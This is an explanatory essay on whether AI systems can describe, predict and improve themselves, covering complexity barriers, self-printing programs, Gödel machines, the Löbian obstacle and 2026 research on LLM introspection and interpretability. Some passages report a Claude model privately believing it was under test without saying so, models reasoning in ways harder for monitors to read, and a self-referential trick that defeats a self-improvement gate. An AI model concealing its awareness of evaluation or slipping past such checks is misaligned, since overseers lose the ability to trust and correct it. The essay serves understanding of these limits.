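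In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that for some number c greater than 0, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers then proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true.

The evidence for such hypotheses was mostly that many people had looked for better methods and failed. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch gives this as a reason to believe two similar conjectures, but adds that it is not mathematical evidence. In an earlier post on the same blog, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists were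 unlikely to disprove it soon.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October without human input, while producing 14 million tokens (pieces of words) of output. Ignoring a less important factor, the number of steps in OpenAI's method is at most

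2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c, however small, the exponent eventually falls below cn. This is what the hypothesis said could not happen. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

The new method is no use in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions just tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. Those programs solve many large practical cases, although nobody can guarantee they will be fast on every case.

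The refutation also doesn't make other hard problems easier to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the new method doesn't help. Results that depended on the hypothesis are not necessarily false, but they need new proofs.

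A barrier in computing may be a theorem or only a widely shared guess. The halting problem, Rice's theorem, the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, and the exponential cost of chess on larger boards are all theorems. An AI system that found a better method for 3-SAT would not weaken any of them. In practice, systems also fall well short of what the theorems allow. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems on 6 October, its AI had solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given.

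The most important unproven guess is that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check whether 300 given users are all friends, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all possible groups. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people had once thought other problems hopeless too.

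If P = NP and the resulting method were fast enough to use, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI systems, and anyone else with a computer, could then quickly work out many consequences that now take years to discover. But Fortnow notes that the method might be too slow ever to use. Even if P ≠ NP, programs may work well on the cases that people care about. Perfect play on ever larger chessboards provably takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP.

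## How a program can describe, predict and rewrite itself

In chess and 3-SAT, the problem is separate from the program that works on it. Premise 4 of the argument concerns a system that works on itself, so the system needs a description of its own code. A program can contain a complete description of itself, although this seems impossible at first because the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever.

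### A text that serves twice

Programmers avoid the regress by using one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as the material the instruction applies to. It works in English too:

> Print this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the same line again. Here is a program in the language Python that does the same:

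```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text with a gap marked %r. The second line prints that text with a quoted copy of itself in the gap. The output is the two-line program, character for character.

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that the trick works for much more than printing. His recursion theorem starts with any program F that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other input x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program p that does to x whatever F would do if someone had also given it the text of p. Three steps produce it:

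1. For any program text e, let D(e) be the program "run e on the inputs e and x".
2. Write a program B that takes e and x, works out the text of D(e), and runs F on that text and x.
3. Let p be D(B). Given x, p runs B on the inputs B and x. B then runs F on the text of D(B), which is p, and x.

A program can count its own characters, search itself for bugs or simulate the first thousand steps of its own run without being given its text as input. The extra code it needs to reproduce that text is short. But like any specification, the text is complete only at one layer of abstraction, and it describes the program's rules, not the state of its memory at a given moment.

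### The Gödel machine

A program that contains its own code could also rewrite it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may change any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorem relies on a mathematical sentence that refers to itself. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, but the design shows what self-improvement from a full specification would involve.

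The machine starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which can be as poor as its makers like. The other is a proof searcher, which starts from axioms (statements it takes as given) about the following:

- **The hardware.** For example, one axiom might state that the number marking the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump.
- **The environment.** The axioms might fix its behaviour completely, or only state that it follows some unknown computer program.
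- **The initial code.** These axioms give the machine's own starting text, including the proof searcher and the axioms themselves. The trick with the self-printing program makes this possible.
- **The utility function.** This is the quantity that the machine tries to make as large as possible.

Further axioms cover rewards, costs and the ordinary mathematics of probability. A typical utility function is

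u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, t is the current step, T is the machine's last step, and r is the reward at each step. E_μ is the expected value, an average over all possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities μ.

The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs that write them. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a new theorem, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Each proof-writing program is paired with a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*. The search ends when it proves the target theorem for some future step t₁:

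u(state at t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at t₁ with the switch off)

If the switch is on, the machine runs the switchprog, which may replace all of its software. Otherwise it continues as before and keeps searching. The theorem refers to a future step, t₁, because checking the proof takes time. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine turns on the switch, waits for t₁ to pass, and then hands control to the switchprog.

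Suppose a machine with a million steps left earns one point every 100 steps. It finds a rewrite that takes 10,000 steps to install, earns a point every 50 steps from then on, and deletes the proof searcher. This rewrite would bring in 19,800 points, compared with 10,000 without a rewrite. But if the searcher would find another rewrite 50,000 steps later that also takes 10,000 steps to install and then earns a point every 10 steps, waiting would bring in 94,500 points. The first rewrite therefore does not satisfy the target theorem, although it would nearly double the machine's score.

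Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that it is better than keeping the current program and continuing to search. The value of continuing includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because if the searcher is poor, waiting is worth little and a mediocre rewrite can pass.

### What the guarantee depends on

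The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that only instructions change memory, a cosmic ray can spoil a rewrite even though its proof is flawless. Schmidhuber suggests probabilistic axioms for error-prone hardware. Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such agents still have to assume how likely various environments are, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

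The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. If there are 64 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/64²⁰ of the time, so the search can take around 10³⁶ times as long as running that program alone. In principle, the machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it first has to find a proof using the slow one.

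Gödel's theorem implies that some helpful rewrites can't be proved helpful, so the machine has to ignore them. Schmidhuber overstates the case when he replies that people can't do much either if a rewrite has no proof. DeepMind's researchers had no proof that self-play would produce a superhuman Go player, and found out by trying it. Schmidhuber's other reply is better, because the machine only has to prove which option is worth more, not exactly how much each is worth. If a rewrite halves a routine's running time and takes almost no time to install, the comparison may be easy.

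A Gödel machine might also rewrite itself in ways that don't make it more capable. Schmidhuber describes a machine that spends 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware, but he also describes a task where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever. On that task, the machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving higher utility doesn't prove that an agent can solve problems beyond its resources.

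The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that, under some common assumptions, agents able to make such changes will choose not to.

Something has to stay fixed while a system judges a change to itself. According to earlier research cited in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026), anyone who builds a Gödel machine must either add evaluators of evaluators without end or declare one of them fixed. Schmidhuber sees no such regress, because a proof that one rewrite is good also covers the later rewrites it leads to. The proof does cover them, but only relative to the axioms and utility function that people supplied at the start. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Kleene's construction to language models and matches the result to the Gödel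 machine, and it too takes its axioms and utility function from outside.

### Acting against a prediction

The contradiction behind the halting problem also arises in predicting a program's choices. Suppose a predictor takes the text of any program and outputs whether that program will turn left or right at a junction. By the recursion theorem, someone can write a program that runs the predictor on its own text and then turns the opposite way. For that program, the predictor is either wrong or never produces an answer. The same is true if the predictor is part of the program, as a self-model would be. No program can always predict its own choice correctly if it can read the prediction and act against it.

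The contradiction arises only if the program receives the prediction. A second, slower predictor could run the whole program, including its call to the first predictor, and be right every time, as long as the program never receives the result. Predicting a probability can also avoid the contradiction. If a program turns left with probability 1 − q whenever the announced probability of left is q, then an announcement of 50% is correct.

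The same trick works against the checks a system might run before rewriting itself. Such a check, or gate, might be meant to approve a new program exactly when that program is better than the current one. But someone can write a new program that runs the gate on its own text, then performs worse than the current program if the gate approves it and better if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either gives the wrong verdict on this program or never gives one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies such gates with self-referential constructions, and classes the Gödel machine as a gate that requires a proof. If its axioms are true, a proof-based gate never approves a bad change, but it must reject some good ones.

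### Knowing a decision before making it

In *A Turing test for free will*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns to decisions. He defines a decider as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and answers yes or no, such as a thermostat or a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. If there is no time limit, the halting problem implies that no general method can determine whether every decider will reach a decision, or what that decision will be. With a time limit, a general method exists, but for some decisions it must take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd extends this to deciders that answer questions about their own decisions, and concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself".

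The theorem concerns methods that work for every decider, so it doesn't establish Lloyd's further claim that anyone who wants to know a decision has to put in at least as much effort as the decider. Some deciders are easy to predict, and Lloyd himself is an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant where he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered the chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife could predict his order from the pattern without simulating his brain.

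The theorem also counts steps, not seconds. A computer that runs the same steps ten times as fast can learn a program's decision first.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, propose a different limit that doesn't depend on speed. They conjecture that a general-purpose computer typically can't reproduce a process's output without simulating the process almost exactly, step by step. They allow exceptions, such as processes with obvious inefficiencies that the computer can skip, and have not been able to settle the conjecture. If it is true, a typical system that fully predicted itself would have to contain something close to a second copy of itself.

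### Measuring oneself

The limits so far concern what a system will do, but its knowledge of the present is also limited. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can exactly measure every possible state of a system that contains the observer.

If a computer has 300 bits of memory and uses 100 of them to record its own state, the record can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. The whole memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so many different states must produce the same record. Breuer's proof also covers systems with infinitely many states, where this counting argument is not enough. It holds whether the system's laws are deterministic or random, and in both classical and quantum physics.

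A self-printing program doesn't violate this limit, because it reproduces only its own fixed text, not the computer's whole memory. The Gödel machine has a related difficulty when it reads its own memory, because the number marking the current instruction changes many times during the reading. Schmidhuber's design therefore first checks whether a part of memory will stay unchanged while it is being read. If it won't, the machine can sometimes still deduce the value from its code.

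### Wolpert on self-simulation and mutual prediction

In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) used Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. The simulated computer runs the same simulation, so each simulation contains another. The proof assumes that some program can reproduce the workings of the universe, and that the universe allows for a computer that can run any program, with memory that can grow as needed. Wolpert doesn't claim that the actual universe meets these conditions.

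Self-simulation also takes time, and Wolpert examines how much longer it takes to simulate a period than the period itself lasts. By Rice's theorem, many general questions about such simulations have no algorithm that can answer them in every case.

In 2008 Wolpert proved limits that don't involve computers. He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up with a question about the world and then gives a yes-or-no answer. A measuring instrument, a weather forecaster and a person recalling yesterday all qualify. If someone asks a device whether its answer to that very question will be "no", either answer is wrong, so there is something that even a well-built device can't infer.

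Two devices can't reliably infer each other's answers either, if the question put to one doesn't restrict the question put to the other. Suppose someone asks device A, "Will B answer yes?" and device B, "Will A answer no?" If A is right, the two answers are the same, and if B is right, they differ, so at least one device must be wrong.

Under Wolpert's proof, a system's designers might be able to predict its every answer, or the system might be able to predict all of theirs, but not both. The proof doesn't determine which side, if either, has this advantage.

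### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine may have to evaluate a successor that will keep proving theorems and rewriting itself. The machine can't foresee every rewrite without doing the successor's work in advance. It would be much easier to argue that the successor will make only the changes it has proved good, and that whatever it proves is true. But if the successor uses the same axioms, the machine has to prove that its own proof system proves only true statements.

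Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. Write □p for "the system can prove p", where the system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

If the system can prove □p → p, then it can prove p.

The statement □p → p means "if I can prove p, then p is true". It looks harmless, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence about itself:

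1. Suppose the system can prove □p → p.
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if the system can prove L, then p". This is possible for much the same reason as a self-printing program.
3. The system can now reason as follows. "Suppose I can prove L. Then I can prove what L means, that if I can prove L, then p. I can also prove that I can prove L, by checking the proof. So I can prove p."
4. By step 1, it can go on: "So p is true." It has now shown that if it can prove L, then p. But that is L, so it has proved L.
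5. Since it has proved L, it can prove p.

A system that could vouch for all of its own proofs could therefore prove everything, including that 0 equals 1.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-improving agents, which became known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent can prove that a proof system weaker than its own is trustworthy, so it can approve a successor that uses that system. That successor can approve only a successor with a still weaker system. If the first agent's system has ten such levels below it, the tenth successor cannot approve another.

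The obstacle arises when an agent relies on reasoning that its successor has yet to do. Some rewrites don't require this. For example, an agent that replaces a sorting routine with a faster one can prove that both always give the same output, so it doesn't have to trust a future proof.

### Proposed ways round it

One approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, whether the system is entitled to assert a statement, and builds systems that can affirm their own soundness in that sense. This approach covers a successor that only thinks while the first agent acts. For a system that rewrites itself, it could mean barring changes to some of the source code. The problem remains much harder for successors that act for themselves.

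Another approach is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences and a few standard principles, such as that whenever the system proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

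Agents could also use estimates instead of requiring certainty. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to a system that revises its estimates in response to new arguments. Such a system might plausibly trust itself. If it learned that a convincing argument for some conclusion existed, it could change its estimate without seeing the argument.

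In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove early results for agents that reason with probabilities. Their first theorem covers an agent that picks its response to every possible observation in advance and whose success depends only on its outward behaviour. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same result by acting differently. But it also never has to trust a later version of itself, since it makes all its choices at once. The second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time but assumes that its choices never work against each other, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". Neither theorem accounts for how long the agent thinks, although faster thinking is one of the main reasons to rewrite a program.

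An earlier proposal, reflective oracles, lets agents form beliefs about themselves and other agents like them. As *Seeking Collaborators* explains, it assumes that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, which doesn't appear feasible in our universe. It also wouldn't explain how an agent could trust a successor without foreseeing everything it will do, which is harder than trusting one whose every action it can foresee.

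In practice, engineers can replace proof with testing, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee, but the system no longer has to find a proof before it rewrites itself. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that accepts a rewrite once the statistical evidence for it is strong enough, and that limits the risk over the whole series of rewrites. The overall limit matters because small risks accumulate. If each of 100 accepted changes independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%. A stricter test prevents more of these mistakes but rejects more good changes and takes longer.

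### Partial self-knowledge

None of these results stops a system from knowing a lot about itself. It could have proofs about its own code like those for seL4, even if it can predict its next decision only by making it. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that models itself but can't know what another minute of thought will produce. The player expects that thought to aim at winning, so it has a reason to keep thinking.

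*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, introduced a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning. They want an agent to reason reliably about a more capable future version of itself. The agent can't list that version's actions, so it has to prove something about all of them at once, for example that they will all keep a power station's temperature below a limit.

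Sometimes a program's prediction of its own choice can even cause that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) analyses FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies of FairBot meet, each one's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate. Their code makes it provable that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, they will cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, provided the length limit is high enough. Both copies find it and cooperate.

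*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the same result for a similar program under weaker assumptions about how long proofs about proofs have to be. Self-reference makes prediction impossible for a program that does the opposite of what is predicted, but it makes prediction possible here because FairBot acts in line with the proof.

Designers face the same limits on prediction, but they too can manage with partial knowledge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its makers knew how it searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win.

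Designers have one advantage over a system that tries to predict itself, which is that they can run a copy on a faster computer and record what it does. If they hide the result from the original, it can't use the prediction to do something different. This works only if the copy gets the same inputs the original will get, which is easy to arrange for a program that plays chess against itself but may be impossible for one that talks to strangers on the internet.

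Premise 4 holds only in a limited form. A system can have its complete code, derive facts about itself that nobody had noticed and use some of them to improve itself. But its designers have the same code, so reading it gives the system no information that they lack. To get further than they do, as AlphaZero did with the rules of chess, the system needs more computing power, more time or a better method.

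## What current AI systems know about themselves

The self-printing program in the last section is two lines long, and anyone who knows Python can see how it works. A language model is much harder to read. It consists of code written by engineers and a long list of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model predicts text a little better. Together, the code and weights determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, so they completely specify its computation.

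Every step in a model's computation is simple arithmetic. Much of it happens in *neurons*, units that multiply each number they receive by a weight, add up the results and pass the total through a fixed function. If a neuron receives 2 and 5 and its weights are 3 and −1, the total is 1. This is easy to check, but it doesn't show what the neuron does for the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights. Reading one per second for eight hours a day would take about 760 years and still wouldn't explain why the model answers as it does.

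Having a complete specification of a system is not the same as understanding it. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of a team that studies the insides of language models, calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

A model uses its weights to produce every word, but it can't read them because they aren't part of its input text. Its knowledge of itself can come from text about AI in its training data, from some access to its own activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), or from outside tools that analyse its weights and activations.

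### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, and another worked out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

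Schoolbooks teach that method, and Claude had presumably read many explanations of it. Its answer described well how people add, but Claude itself adds differently.

Even when a model correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

### Describing trained behaviour

Some of a model's self-descriptions can't have been copied from its training text. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to always pick the riskier option in multiple-choice questions. The training examples did not describe this behaviour, but the model later described itself with words such as "bold". Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

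In a later experiment, Plunkett and colleagues made the answers harder to guess by training models to give the features of a choice randomly generated weights. The models could then report those weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may have stored this knowledge during training rather than observed themselves as they decided. In both experiments, the researchers knew the answers before the models did, because they had chosen the training data.

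### Does a model know more than an observer?

You can tell you are hungry without watching how you behave, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that privileged access matters for language models because, without it, a model's report about itself might rest on evidence that anyone could use.

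One way to test whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour is to compare it with an outside observer. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model might have worked out what it would answer and reported that. This would still be privileged access, but the model would be running its usual computation rather than inspecting it.

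Song and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can check whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". They can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. If models had privileged access, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities, but they did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares these two studies and calls the overall evidence mixed.

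Song and colleagues also asked models to estimate their *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models' temperatures.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments that had seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some examples and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, but a simple classifier given only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues made the groups independent of what the sentences meant, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the larger group.

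### Planting a concept

Researchers can rule out clues in the input by planting an internal state in a model and testing whether the model detects it. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in October 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a list of numbers that represented bread. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

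An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by starting to write about bread, reading its own words and concluding that something was wrong.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. Injections didn't make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports. Claude often failed to notice weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answers. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers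 suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation. Claude normally dismissed the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, Claude accepted it as intended. Claude's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and someone who could edit them could give it a false memory of its intentions.

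### Which results held up in 2026

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that two such models detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms under several wordings of the question, though some other wordings produced them.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. When Google's Gemma3-27B had been trained only to predict text, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage, the ability first appeared when training contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones. Later training may also suppress the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusals from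 the finished Gemma model, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept into three open models at one of ten marked places in a prompt and asked them where it was, if anywhere. The models found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Injecting random numbers of the same size did not produce this result, so the size of the disturbance can't explain it. However, the researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best. The models also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of trials without one.

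It is less clear what the models are detecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for instance by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both models may therefore have detected only that something was odd.

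A simple program could also report changes to its own activations. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The rule would often be right without needing any representation of what it was monitoring. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change and does more than translate it into words.

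Noticing that something is odd takes much less self-knowledge than understanding how one works, just as a driver can hear a strange noise from an engine without knowing how to improve it.

### How much a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, tried to measure how much of its internal state a language model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed the pattern of activations that, averaged over many texts, made the model more likely to produce that word later. Combinations of a few of these patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

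To test whether the patterns affected the model's answers, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They then split the representations of many concepts into the part made of such patterns and the rest. Swapping the first part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, even though the rest made up about 93% of the representation.

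Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another test, in which Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The part of the network that writes Spanish apparently doesn't depend on the part that names the language.

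The method covers only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss things. Even so, a model that relied on introspection to improve itself could probably report little about most of its workings.

### Reading the neurons

Outside tools can examine a model without depending on what it can report. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

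Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret because each responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate these concepts and studied that network instead.

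In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and had helped make the original case for superposition. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs turn out to have developed them in sequence, each from the one before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

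Other studies point the same way:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the features that a second network extracts. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of what individual neurons do. From a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy.
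- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The same neuron can still serve different purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

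Larger models may take more work to understand, even if each neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per word to keep the increase in error to 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needs only 21.5%, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

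Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that, through a statistical error, appeared to show the fish responding to pictures of people. An AI system that studied itself with these methods could be misled too, so it would have to test each explanation by changing the network and checking the result.

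If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, self-study becomes much more practical. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that extra training had hidden in a model. Adjusting selected neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. A Claude agent helped choose neurons, though in open models rather than in Claude. An AI system with a copy of its own weights could presumably find and change the neurons behind one of its weaknesses in the same way, without any introspection. Its designers could use the same tools on the same weights.

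A description of every neuron in a network would be more like a parts list than an explanation of how the network works. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is harder to monitor them by reading what they write.

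### A system with no self-model

Some designers might prefer a system that knows nothing about itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposes an AI system whose world model contains no concept of "me". The system would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, such as text from the internet. To find a cure for cancer, people would have it search its world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. They would then try the treatment described in that scenario. The system might know from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project, but it would not know that it was that project.

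The hope is that such a system would not try to manipulate people or protect itself, because it would not know that its answers affected anything. The author calls the proposal preliminary brainstorming and admits that it has costs. A person has to carry out every plan, and the design seems incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models. A scenario might also leave out something important, such as a plague started by the cure.

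It may also be impossible to prevent a system from forming a self-model. One commenter objected that a system that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows it has those effects, so training for good predictions may produce a self-model nobody intended. The commenter saw no way to tell in advance whether this would happen. In response, the author conceded that one of the proposal's main examples was doubtful.

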